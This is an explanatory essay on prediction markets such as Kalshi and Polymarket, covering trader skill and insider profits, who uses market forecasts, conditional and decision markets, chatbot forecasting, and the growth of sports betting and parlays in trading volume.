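A sponsor can use these formulas to decide how much to offer. Suppose the research costs $10,000 and will probably change a 50% estimate to either 80% or 20%. For one trader to have an expected profit of $10,000, b must be about $52,000, which limits the sponsor's loss to about $36,000. Traders have no reason to distrust the program's offers, because everyone knows the sponsor is prepared to lose money.

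There is some evidence that this design makes good use of what people know. In a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets using Hanson's rule were more accurate than markets with ordinary order books. The result doesn't show that anyone would pay for markets that use Hanson's rule, and few people do.

Whitaker and Mazlish offer several reasons. Prices are easy to copy, so if one town pays for a flood forecast, its neighbors can read it for free. A market has to reward many traders, while a consultancy is a single team that can also explain its reasoning. And many decisions would be the same at 60% as at 63%, so a buyer may not care about the extra accuracy.

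The forum post *How AI will save prediction markets* notes that an exchange can also subsidize a market in the hope of earning trading fees. Kalshi pays members small daily sums for posting offers in selected markets. But an exchange that wants fees would naturally subsidize the contracts that people will trade heavily, which may not be the ones with the most useful prices.

### A crowd or an informed minority?

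If Kyle is right, a few traders should supply most of the information and many others should lose to them. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung tested this in 2026 on Polymarket's records for 2023 to 2025, which cover 1.72 million accounts and nearly $14 billion of trading. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* describes how they compared each account's trades with trades in random directions. If an account won more than luck could plausibly explain, they classed its owner as skilled.

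Only 3.1% of accounts, or about 53,000, qualified as skilled, and another 0.1% were market makers. Together the two groups took more than 30% of the profits. The skilled traders were usually the first to react to news, and about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, according to The Jerusalem Post. Gómez-Cram argues in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this challenges the idea that markets are accurate because they draw on a large and diverse crowd.

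Part of the finding follows from how the traders were selected. Traders selected for winning will mostly have bought the right side, so their trades will seem to have improved the price. Better evidence of skill is that 44% of the skilled traders still counted as skilled on data that hadn't been used to select them. If they had just been lucky, presumably only a few percent would have passed again. But more than half did not pass, so the truly skilled group may be smaller than 3%.

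Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that profits on Polymarket were even more concentrated. Across 588 million trades, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. But they ranked users by how much they won, so the top 1% could include someone who made one huge, lucky bet. Users' results in one month only modestly predicted their results in the next, and even this may come from which users stay in the data.

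The winners in their study also tended to post offers and wait, while the losers accepted offers already posted. Some of the winners' profit may therefore come from patience rather than from knowing more about the event. Akey and colleagues think inside information is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results.

The 2024 election fits the same pattern. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi customers who made a single trade, most of them pro-Harris, had the lowest returns. The losing majority contributes little information, but without its money the minority would have much less reason to collect any.

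### Who paid on the Bezos contract?

On February 3, 2026, Kalshi opened trading on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The contract started at 62 cents and briefly reached 95. The next day a surge of No buyers pushed it down to about 40 cents. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity members had traded on them. The contract resolved to No.

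Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that the makers made $29,274, even though they were on the other side of those trades. Other takers had bought 518,000 Yes contracts at an average of 19 cents and lost about $98,000. About $69,000 of that went to takers who bought No, and the makers kept the rest. No buyers paid an average of about 81 cents, so many of them must have bought after the Yes price had already fallen, and the fraternity members probably got only part of the $69,000.

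This was typical of what Bartlett and O'Hara call single-name contracts, which concern one company or person. They compared about 15,000 of these with 460,000 contracts on subjects such as inflation, share indexes and Bitcoin, where no one is likely to know the answer in advance. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on the single-name group and 0.82 cents on the others. The single-name total breaks down as follows:

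| Outcome | Makers won from takers who were wrong | Makers lost to takers who were right | Makers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | $18.22 million | $11.97 million | $6.25 million |
| Yes | $6.65 million | $8.31 million | −$1.66 million |

Takers who were wrong lost about $24.9 million in all. Roughly four-fifths of that went to takers who were right, and makers kept the rest. These figures exclude fees and assume that makers held every contract until it resolved, which Polymarket's records suggest they mostly do.

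The table alone doesn't show that the winners knew anything, because in any betting market the losers pay the winners. To test whether they did, Bartlett and O'Hara looked at periods when trading was most one-sided and prices were between 30 and 70 cents. Single-name contracts ended in Yes 35.9% of the time after takers had mostly bought Yes, and 22.0% after they had mostly bought No. For contracts on broader subjects, the rates were 50.0% and 50.2%. So one-sided trading carried information about single companies and people, but none about Bitcoin or inflation.

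In the standard theory, makers protect themselves from informed traders by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. On an event contract, this can't work for long. A maker who sells Yes at 50 cents to someone who knows the answer loses 50 cents. If a fifth of takers are that well informed, the maker needs to charge everyone 10 cents above the fair price to break even. The margin on Kalshi was about 3 cents, which covers the maker's losses only if no more than 6% of takers are that well informed.

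Makers survived because takers paid too much for Yes. Single-name contracts traded an average of 4.5 points above the rate at which they paid out, and those priced in the forties ended in Yes only 37% of the time. The losing traders shared a bias toward Yes, which pushed prices too high, whereas the noise in Kyle's model is random and makers can allow for it. These traders' losses pay for the information in the price, but their bias makes the price a worse forecast.

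Bartlett and O'Hara found that selling Yes on every single-name contract to profit from the bias would have earned $9.91 million before fees, more than twice what makers earned by trading on both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from contract to contract, and the worst losses would all have come on contracts that resolved to Yes, where informed buyers had known the answer. Makers' own purchases of Yes partly protected them on those contracts.

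Makers can still lose when informed traders outnumber the optimists. Another Kalshi contract was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its January 2026 earnings call. Three minutes in, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said "Warner Brothers," and the Yes price jumped. The informed traders here were those who had read the rules and knew that only the exact phrase counted. Over the next 40 minutes they bought No until the Yes price fell from about 90 cents to below 40, and makers lost $85,407.

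The overpayment has grown even as more professionals have arrived. Until late 2024, single-name takers were wrong about as often as one would predict from how many of them bought Yes and how many contracts ended in Yes. By early 2026, they were wrong 10 to 18 percentage points more often than that. Bartlett and O'Hara think Kalshi's growth brought in optimistic takers faster than money to bet against them.

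## Who uses the forecasts?

Anyone can read a market price for free, so the forecasts that traders' losses help pay for could in principle inform millions of people. But a forecast is useful only if it could change someone's decision, and it is much easier to count readers than to find decisions that a price changed.

Dan Schwarz looked for demand in an essay for the magazine Asterisk (2026), *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* He started with about 194,000 questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, most of them from 2024 to early 2026. He removed sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other subjects that he thought could never be useful, and had AI tools sort the rest. About 6,800 questions remained, and he matched them to five possible benefits:

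| Benefit | Example | Trading volume | Schwarz's view of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | $3.8 billion | Clear for wars, weak for health and climate |
| Interpreting news | How much did the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raise the chance of a US recession? | $1.25 billion | Weak, since other forecasts exist |
| Planning for policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | $1.42 billion | Weak, though tariff prices are valuable |
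| Holding leaders to account | Will Donald Trump carry out a threat to strike Iran? | $173 million | Weak |
| Producing new information | Which company will have the best AI model? | $25 million (AI only) | Promising, but the questions are poor |

Schwarz thinks energy traders and shipping companies benefit most from forecasts about wars, because a price on one specific risk could help them decide whether to reroute a ship. He doesn't name a company that has used a price this way. His main evidence of demand is that news outlets quote the prices, which also lets professionals who never visit Polymarket see them.

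Schwarz points out that prediction markets track known dangers and rarely reveal new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. He cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus, where no money changes hands. When Kalshi later offered weekly contracts on case numbers, they averaged only $8,000 in trading. One contract, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000, was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved to Yes. No hospital system or health agency seems to have adopted the prices.

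Schwarz thinks the heavily traded prices in the three categories where he found weak demand are accurate but have little effect. About 85% of the money in the news category is on US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast, though prediction markets can react faster. The accountability category has one impressive case. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of a US strike on Iran's nuclear program while prices implied a 58% chance that week, and US bombers set out soon afterward. But two-thirds of the money in that category was on the Jeffrey Epstein files.

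Schwarz runs FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, so he stands to gain if people decide that markets aren't meeting the demand for forecasts. But he also spent years building an internal market at Google and working as Metaculus's chief technology officer. His conclusions about demand are still an insider's judgment, because he measured how much people traded but not who read the prices. The best support for them is the record of Metaculus, which by his account has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact." Accuracy alone therefore doesn't seem to bring in users.

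### Journalists and other professional readers

News organizations are the most visible users. The Roosevelt Institute's *Prediction Markets Across Sports, Media, and Finance* (2026), which argues for tighter regulation, found that five of the 20 largest communications companies in the S&P 500 had built market data into their products. CNN, CNBC and Fox use Kalshi's prices in their programs, and Google shows prices from both Kalshi and Polymarket when people search for future events. Outside that group, The Wall Street Journal and its sister publications display Polymarket's odds. CBS uses Kalshi's data in its election coverage, and *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Kalshi also sponsors the network.

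*How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and early July 2026, CNN ran at least 115 segments featuring Kalshi, and CNBC published 58 articles that did little more than report a Kalshi price. These counts are poor evidence that editors find the prices informative. Kalshi reportedly pays CNBC for using its data, and CNBC also earns money for each viewer who becomes a Kalshi customer and owns a small stake in the company. If the forecasts were worth a lot to news organizations, we would expect those organizations to pay Kalshi. Rupar and Legum also found at least 22 CNBC pieces about Kalshi that didn't disclose the relationship.

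Broadcasters don't always explain the prices correctly. In January 2026, a Kalshi contract implied a 43% chance that Trump would acquire part of Greenland, and a CNN host took this to mean that "a lot of people made bets." A price of 43 cents doesn't show how many people traded, and Kalshi doesn't publish that number. *The Prediction Market Predicament* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that at a conference in September, the chief executives of The New York Times and The Atlantic questioned whether embracing the markets could undermine readers' trust.

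In a broader count, *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) collected 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction markets, and found only 1,582 sentences that quoted odds. After a price moved by at least five points amid heavy one-sided trading, journalists quoted the contract's odds within a week in about 1.4% of cases. The rate was 0.55% for the least-traded fifth of contracts and 6.9% for the most-traded fifth. This fits Schwarz's view that journalists use prices to follow stories that are already prominent. However, nearly all of these articles predate the CNN and CNBC deals, and the study did not measure how readers reacted.

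The company that owns the New York Stock Exchange sells professional traders a feed of Polymarket data and has announced an investment of about $2 billion in Polymarket. Paid subscriptions are better evidence of demand for the forecasts than a sponsored television segment, although some subscribers may want the data only to trade on Polymarket themselves.

Anthony Diercks, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, co-wrote the favorable study of Kalshi's inflation and unemployment forecasts. Its results give policymakers a reason to look at Kalshi's prices, but they aren't evidence that those prices have ever changed the Fed's interest-rate decisions.

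### Companies that ran their own markets

The evidence that prices changed decisions is better for markets inside companies. In 2011, Ford said it had decided against offering a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading among its employees. According to *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), staff traded a contract for each proposed feature, which paid out if a focus group showed enough interest in the feature at a given price. Focus groups are expensive and small, so Ford combined the market's forecast with the focus group's response.

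The account comes from a Ford press release, so it may exaggerate the market's influence. The prices were also too high for most features. Contracts below about 70 cents paid out less often than their prices implied, and features that divided the employees never seemed to win over a focus group. But this bias makes the decision to reject a feature look safer, since a low-priced feature was probably even less popular than its price implied.

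Google let all its employees trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, with $10,000 in prizes each quarter. For six quarters in a row, it had failed to hire a senior executive to lead a new project, and traders had predicted this. Another executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing," and announced changes to the plans for the team and the kind of candidate Google wanted. Google made the hire that quarter. Management already knew about the six failures, so it might have changed its plans without the market. But the market also revealed that employees had expected the failures, which people rarely tell their bosses.

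Ford also ran markets on weekly car sales. Their mean squared error was 25% lower than that of the company's own forecaster, though a gap that large could be due to chance. Ford plans its production around sales forecasts, so even a modest improvement could save money. At Koch Industries, a conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals, the manager who started the market also wanted it to teach colleagues to think in probabilities and acknowledge their mistakes. If it did, the company benefited even when nobody acted on the market's prices.

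Few companies followed. When the study appeared in a journal as *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), it still described businesses and policymakers as slow to use such markets in making decisions. Google abandoned its first market in 2011, and Schwarz set up a new one in 2020. According to a summary of his history of the project, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), employees supplied plenty of predictions, but it was hard to turn them into something decision-makers could act on.

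### Why haven't accurate odds changed more?

The blogger Scott Alexander had predicted that large, lightly regulated markets on world events would transform society. In January 2026 he wrote in *Mantic Monday*, the forecasting column on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that such markets now existed but he didn't "feel revolutionized." He didn't think inaccurate prices were the reason. Traders then gave Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, a 20% chance of losing power by the end of the month, and Alexander thought this was probably as good an estimate as anyone could make.

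He suggested that people might not have caught on. News articles about the protests in Iran didn't mention the 20% figure, even though most readers would want to know whether the protests were likely to succeed. This explanation has weakened as more news organizations quote the odds.

Perhaps probabilities also matter less than forecasters think. Alexander imagined a State Department official who would change plans slightly if the chance of Khamenei's departure were 40% instead of 20%. If most decisions are like the town's purchase of flood barriers, which made sense at either 20% or 30%, more accurate probabilities will help a few people slightly and make no difference to the rest.

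Alexander's most optimistic suggestion was that public debate had already improved, with fewer people insisting that the protests were certain to succeed or certain to fail. He had no measurements to support this. Schwarz makes a similar argument in an interview with Clara Collier (*Behind the scenes*). He says that readers can't make sense of "58%" in a headline without thinking about probability, and that getting used to doing so may eventually matter more than any particular forecast. Collier has mixed feelings, because the same headlines encourage people to treat the news like a gambling app.

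Alexander also thought that the exchanges might be asking the wrong questions. When he listed the forecasts on which important disagreements depend, he came up with questions like these:

- Will building more homes lower rents, and by how much?
- Will selling American chips to China help it win the AI race?
- If the US tries to rebuild Venezuela's government, will that work or backfire?

Such questions take years to settle, depend on what someone decides to do, or are hard to write rules for. This seems to be his most convincing explanation, because slow, thinly traded questions attract neither gamblers nor professionals.

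Schwarz thinks that writing better questions is by far the easiest improvement the exchanges could make. He cites Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI model as a bad question, because a public vote on a website decides the result and a one-week forecast is too short to help anyone choose a supplier. In his view, a question is good if a skilled forecaster who keeps researching it keeps changing their answer. He thinks exchanges could earn fees from such questions, since some would also be fun to bet on. This seems more plausible for questions about tariffs than for questions about rents.

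Alexander would let users write questions for real money and keep a share of the trading. When he proposed this to Polymarket, the company cited regulation and the risk that badly written rules would damage its reputation.

### If we do this, what follows?

Several of the missing questions are about what would happen if someone took a particular action. Hanson's conditional bets, which are called off unless a condition holds, are meant to answer them. Alexander calls these conditional markets the strongest case for prediction markets being revolutionary. Their flaw is that the price reflects what tends to accompany an action, which may not be what the action causes.

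Alexander illustrates this with a presidential election and a possible oil discovery. The oil would help the economy whoever won, and it would also make voters happier with the Republicans, who hold the presidency:

| | Chance | Republican's chance of winning | Growth under a Republican | Growth under a Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| Oil | 25% | 90% | 7% | 10% |

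The Democrat's policies add 3 points of growth with or without oil. But 37.5% of Republican victories come with an oil discovery, compared with 6.25% of Democratic ones. Traders who understand all this would forecast growth of

0.375 × 7% + 0.625 × 2% = 3.9%

under a Republican, and

0.0625 × 10% + 0.9375 × 5% = 5.3%

under a Democrat. The market would therefore show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points, less than half the true one. If the Democrat's policies really added 1 point instead of 3, the forecasts would be 3.9% for the Republican and 3.3% for the Democrat. A voter who wanted growth would then pick the wrong candidate, even though the traders had made no mistake.

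Alexander proposes solving this with a second pair of markets, in which people bet today on the first pair's prices on the day before the election. By then, everyone will know about the oil. The Republican price will be either 7% or 2%, so its expected price today is 3.25%. The Democratic price will be either 10% or 5%, so its expected price is 6.25%. The difference is the correct 3 points.

This solution works only for causes that traders learn about before the election. If voters can tell that their own finances are improving before any statistics show it, the original problem remains. The solution also needs four busy markets on questions that barely attract enough traders for one.

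Further problems arise when market prices determine the decision, as in Hanson's futarchy. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that if a policy is rejected, the bets on it are called off and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. A trader may also profit by getting the worse option chosen, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved for certain kinds of decision market, according to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026).

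Suppose a city will adopt whichever of two plans has the higher price when trading closes. Plan A has an 80% chance of success and a price of 80 cents. Plan B has a 60% chance but a price of only 30 cents. The last trader knows the true chances and trades with Hanson's automatic market maker, with b set at $100. Raising only B's price, to 60 cents, earns nothing, because the city still adopts A and calls off the bets on B. But if the trader also pushes A's price down to 59 cents, the city adopts B, and its chance of success falls from 80% to 60%. The misleading bets on A are called off, so the trader loses nothing on them, and the bets on B have an expected profit of about $19.

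Other traders could push A's price back up if they had time. A more reliable remedy, which the computer scientist Yiling Chen and others have studied, is for the city to choose at random some of the time, so that any bet might count. Choosing at random also separates cause from correlation, because nothing else that affects the outcome can influence the choice. But a mayor would find it hard to defend adopting the less promising plan on purpose. Ford avoided both problems by showing every feature to a focus group, whatever its price in the market.

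### Will people ask a chatbot instead?

Schwarz expects chatbots to become the main way people get forecasts. People already ask them about the risks of a trip or whether new tariffs will survive in court, and the answers contain forecasts even when they don't give a number. He thinks anyone who searches Polymarket for a topic they care about and then asks Claude will prefer Claude's answer, "even if it is less accurate." A chatbot can explain its reasoning, answer follow-up questions and address issues too vague for a contract. In the interview with Collier, he predicted that within five years people would get this information from AI whatever happened to prediction markets. He wasn't sure the markets were still worth the gambling and insider trading that come with them.

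He has little evidence about what people ask for. He cites an OpenAI finding that about 81% of work-related messages to ChatGPT fall into two broad groups: handling information, and making decisions or solving problems. He infers that forecasting is probably a significant part of the second group, but the figure doesn't show how much. His claim about quality is better supported, since the best AI forecasters are now about as good as skilled human forecasters. An ordinary chatbot may be worse, because its developers may not have trained it to forecast.

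A chatbot also answers each person privately, whereas everyone sees the same market price. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a shared price lets people coordinate. After Joe Biden's poor debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw from the election rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day. A donor who wanted Biden to withdraw might hesitate to say so alone, but could now see that others considered it a serious possibility, and knew that those others could see the odds too.

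The argument is plausible, but the Biden case is weak evidence for it. Millions of people had watched the debate and knew that others had too, so donors could have coordinated without the market price. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused the panic. Schwarz does accept the general point, and thinks markets are most likely to become valuable through news coverage that makes their odds a normal part of discussions at work.

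Alexander suggests that a shared number could also come from AI forecasters trading with play money, and that their consensus might become as widely accepted as a real market's price. Today's markets don't always agree on a single number either. In 2024, for example, Kamala Harris's odds differed from one market to another.

Chatbots and markets can also work together. Google already answers some searches with market prices, and X's chatbot, Grok, explains changes in Polymarket's odds. The AIA Forecaster results suggest that using the market price can improve an AI's answers on heavily traded questions. But a question like whether one person's business plan will succeed won't attract a busy market, so a chatbot has to make its own forecast.

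## How did prediction markets come to be mostly sports betting?

In October and November 2024, political contracts made up 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Kalshi didn't offer sports contracts at the time. Once the presidential election was over, customers had much less to bet on. The research firm Sacra (2026) puts Kalshi's volume for that December at $226 million.

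Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025. In one week that winter, sports made up 39% of the $68 million traded, according to the trade publication SGI Europe. The college basketball tournament in March pushed the share past 90%. *Prediction Markets Have Big US Ambitions* (2026), an article in the industry newsletter The Event Horizon, puts sports at almost 87% of Kalshi's $24 billion trading volume in 2025.

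That left a little over $3 billion for everything else, or about $260 million a month. Kalshi had traded nearly that much in the month of December 2024, before it offered sports contracts, so almost all of its growth in 2025 came from sports.

In the week of January 5, 2026, during the football playoffs, sports made up 91.1% of Kalshi's volume, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi, Polymarket Set New Records, Drive Notional Volume to $5.23 Billion*. During the soccer World Cup that summer, Kalshi doubled the trading record it had set a week before the tournament, according to Popper and Cresswell (2026), *Prediction markets Swell to 27% of sports bets during World Cup*. Its app had more daily users than that of either DraftKings or FanDuel, the two largest online sportsbooks in the United States.

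By November 2026, though, sports had apparently fallen to 58% of Kalshi's volume, according to the financial firm Macquarie, quoted in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). Whether sports have become less important to Kalshi depends largely on how one measures volume.

### What volume figures count

Suppose someone buys 100 contracts at 20 cents each. The buyer pays $20, but the exchange's notional volume rises by $100 because it counts every contract as $1, whatever its price. If the buyer later sells the contracts for 30 cents each, the new buyer pays $30 and the notional volume rises by another $100. The total is now $200, although the two buyers have paid only $50 and the clearing house still holds the same $100 as after the first trade.

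A sportsbook would report $20 for the same bet at the same odds, because its handle counts the money customers stake and leaves out what the bookmaker stands to lose. Notional volume includes both sides, so it also counts the $80 that whoever sold the first 100 contracts had to put up.

The gap between the two measures is widest for parlays, which Kalshi calls combos. A parlay is a single bet that pays only if several outcomes, called legs, all happen. If a parlay has 11 unrelated legs, each with a 60% chance, they all happen with probability 0.6¹¹, or about 0.36%. A fair price for a contract that pays $1 is therefore about 0.36 cents, so a $1 bet adds about $275 to the notional volume.

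This has a large effect on the totals. On September 19, 2026, Kalshi's daily volume reached a record $3.01 billion. Long-shot parlays accounted for 38% of it, though buyers staked only $4.1 million on them, according to Tupikova's *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (2026). That is about a third of a cent for each dollar of reported volume.

Notional volume also exaggerates Kalshi's lead over Polymarket. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) counts $114.8 billion of contracts on Kalshi between October 20 and November 18, for which buyers paid $25.4 billion, or an average of 22 cents each. On Polymarket's international exchange, buyers paid $2.4 billion for $4.9 billion of contracts over a similar period, or an average of 49 cents each. Kalshi was about 23 times as large by notional volume, but about 11 times as large by money paid.

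### Has Kalshi moved away from sports?

In May 2026, Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, said that sports were "something like 70%" of its volume. *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?*, another Event Horizon article, puts the share at 61% if one counts only bets on single events. But Kalshi lists parlays as a separate category, and they made up another 26%. *How big is Kalshi's combo parlay market really* puts the sports share of parlay volume at about 99.8%.

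Leaving parlays out makes sports look steadily less important:

| Period in 2026 | Sports without parlays | Sports with parlays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days to May 12 | 61% | 87% |
| A month in May and June | about 50% | 84% |
| Weekend of September 12–13 | 29% | 90% |

The September figures cover a single football weekend, so they exaggerate the trend. Over the 30 days before November 20, sports and parlays together made up about 85% of Kalshi's notional volume (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). By that measure, sports' share has hardly fallen since January, and parlays have replaced many of the single bets.

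However, the 85% overstates sports' share of the money, because notional volume counts cheap parlays at their full payout instead of their price. Macquarie seems to use a different measure. Its November total for Kalshi is $20.1 billion, far below the notional figure and much closer to what buyers paid. If the 15% of contracts that weren't sports cost 50 cents on average, buyers would have spent about $8.6 billion on them, or 34% of the $25.4 billion total they paid. Sports' share would then be 66%, so most of the gap between 85% and 58% could come from counting money instead of contracts. Sieroty doesn't explain how Macquarie measures volume or whether it counts parlays as sports.

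Macquarie puts Kalshi's non-sports volume for November at $8.4 billion, and the midterm elections can account for less than a third of that. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) found that contracts on this year's elections drew $2.7 billion on the two exchanges combined, over the whole campaign. Financial and economic contracts together were under 1% of Kalshi's notional volume, or at most about $1.1 billion. At least $4.6 billion of the non-sports volume therefore came from other kinds of contracts.

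The rest most likely came from cryptocurrency. On May 11, crypto contracts made up 12.3% of Kalshi's volume, or three-quarters of everything besides sports and parlays. In June, Kalshi also introduced Bitcoin perpetual futures, which are bets on Bitcoin's price that have no end date (Zimmerman, 2026, *Kalshi Goes Live With America's First Regulated Bitcoin Perpetual Futures*). They aren't event contracts, and their prices don't represent probabilities. Sacra estimates that crypto perpetuals traded about $7 billion that month, so they could account for most of the $8.4 billion if Macquarie counts them.

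Some of that trading may not reflect much demand. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades in Kalshi's perpetual futures on ether, another cryptocurrency. Trades of a single size made up 63% of the volume, which suggests that computer programs did much of the trading.

Still, some of the shift away from sports is probably real. At the brokerage Robinhood, non-sports contracts rose from about 15% of event trading in the second quarter to 30% in the third, according to Gouker. On Kalshi, they now make up 15% of notional volume, or about $17 billion a month, more than five times their total for all of 2025. Very little of this growth has been in contracts on the economy.

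### Polymarket's two exchanges

Sports made up 38% of volume on Polymarket's international exchange in the year to early 2026. By November their share was 65%, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* (2026). Politics was 12.8%, even though the period included the midterms.

Polymarket's US exchange offered only sports when it opened in late 2025, and sports were still about 99% of its volume in June 2026, as Morrow reported. It has since outgrown Polymarket's international exchange, which traded about seven times as much in April. By November, the US exchange had 11% of all prediction market volume and the international one had 3%. If the US exchange was still 99% sports, sports made up more than 90% of Polymarket's combined volume.

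### Are the exchanges now bigger than the sportsbooks?

According to Macquarie's November figures, trading in sports contracts across the industry totaled $18.8 billion, slightly more than the $18.1 billion that Americans bet with online sportsbooks. These totals don't by themselves show that the exchanges have overtaken the bookmakers.

Earlier comparisons of prediction markets with sportsbooks gave very different results. Pew compared the $24 billion traded on Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange in April with a sportsbook average of $14 billion a month in 2025, but the $24 billion was notional volume and included politics and crypto. Two months later, during the World Cup, the consultancy H2 Gambling Capital estimated that prediction markets had only about 27% of legal US sports betting. Popper and Cresswell caution that even this comparison is imprecise, because the two kinds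 of company calculate activity differently.

Macquarie's comparison probably counts money paid rather than contracts, which would make it fairer than Pew's. But trading volume can still count the same position several times. Someone who buys a contract before a game and sells it at half-time makes two trades, while a sportsbook would record one stake. Some of the volume also comes from professional firms. Institutional accounts, excluding market makers, traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October, up from $622.7 million in April. Chernikova couldn't establish how much of that was on sports, but the economist Eric Zitzewitz told her that some institutions take the other side of parlays and others exploit small traders' biases.

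The exchanges are probably now close to the sportsbooks in size, but the $0.7 billion difference is much too small to show that the exchanges are ahead.

Revenue is harder to inflate than volume, and it supports the same rough conclusion about Kalshi. Sacra estimates that Kalshi's revenue had reached an annual rate of $5 billion by the end of October, while DraftKings expected revenue of $6.5 billion to $6.9 billion for 2026. Kalshi's rate comes from the football season, so its revenue over a full year may be lower.

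### Why exchanges want sports

An exchange earns a fee on each trade, so it earns more when customers trade more often. A bettor who stakes $100 on an election at 50 cents a contract buys 200 contracts and pays Kalshi's standard taker fee of $3.50. If they hold the contracts for 90 days until the election, Kalshi earns nothing more from them. A bettor who stakes $100 at the same price on a game every day for those 90 days pays $315 in fees. Because each game pays out the same day, they can bet the winnings on the next one and don't need $9,000 up front.

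Sacra's *Sports Powering Prediction Market Growth* credits this quick turnover with keeping Kalshi busy after the 2024 election. Sports also provide new games to bet on almost every night, which politics can't. By February 2026, sports brought in about 90% of Kalshi's fees, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in PYMNTS's *Prediction Markets Chip Away at Sports Betting’s Territory* (2026). Polymarket charges no fees on geopolitics, according to Sacra's *Kalshi at $3.5B/year*, so it earns nothing directly from the questions on which its forecasts might matter most.

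The exchanges can also reach customers that sportsbooks can't. They have operated under federal regulation in states where sports betting is illegal, though several states dispute their right to. They also accept customers at 18, while most sportsbooks require them to be 21. DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, called prediction markets a "great substitute" for people in states without legal sportsbooks. He said the customers DraftKings lost in states with legal sportsbooks were mostly people who made it little or no money. That is plausible, because successful bettors have good reason to prefer an exchange that won't limit their bets, though Robins also had a reason to play down the competition.

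Brokers brought in many of the customers. In October 2025, people using Robinhood traded 2.5 billion event contracts, and the company's incoming finance chief said that "a very large chunk" of Kalshi's volume came through Robinhood. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Nears $1.8 Billion Weekly Volume as Prediction Markets Top $2.3 Billion* (2025) also lists the brokerage Webull and the fantasy sports company PrizePicks among the firms offering Kalshi's contracts. Robinhood and the trading firm Susquehanna have since backed a rival exchange of their own, and during the World Cup Robinhood began sending some of the busiest match contracts there instead of to Kalshi.

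### The sportsbooks and leagues join in

In November 2025, Robins said of prediction markets, "we will compete, and we will win," according to Front Office Sports' *DraftKings Eyes Prediction-Markets Domination*. By February 2026, six sports betting and fantasy sports companies had launched prediction products.

Sportsbooks can use an exchange to reach customers in states where they can't take bets. DraftKings now offers event contracts nationwide through its main app, and more than 600,000 customers used them in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *DraftKings’ Prediction Markets Push Is Reshaping Its National Growth Strategy*. DraftKings still has a small share of the market, with $872 million of the $30.8 billion that Macquarie counted in November. FanDuel's separate prediction app had attracted few users by July. But the established betting companies may be catching up. In late November, Kalshi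 had 38% of prediction app downloads, down from 44% a month earlier, while DraftKings had 12% and FanDuel 8%.

Leagues and teams have made deals with the exchanges too. The National Basketball Association announced partnerships with Kalshi and Polymarket and an agreement with the CFTC to protect the integrity of its games, according to Law360's *NBA Strikes Prediction Market Deals With CFTC, Platforms*. In November 2026, the exchange Novig signed deals with seven professional hockey teams (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights*).

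Kalshi bought space on the digital boards beside the field for the later rounds of the World Cup. Broadcasts showed an average of about 0.9 prediction market logos a minute, according to counts by University of Bristol researchers reported in *World Cup Broadcasts Averaged Almost One Prediction Market Logo Per Minute* (Gouker, 2026).

### Products borrowed from sportsbooks

The contracts changed along with the customers. Kalshi had no parlays when the 2025 football season began. In the third quarter of 2026, they accounted for about $68 billion of its notional volume, or nearly half. Parlays also supplied nearly all of the growth on Polymarket's US exchange in one week in September, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026).

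*Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi's customers traded about 2.16 million different parlays on the weekend of September 12–13, with 19.5 million legs between them, an average of nine each. Parlays with at least 11 legs made up 47% of parlay volume but a much smaller share of the money, because their prices were low.

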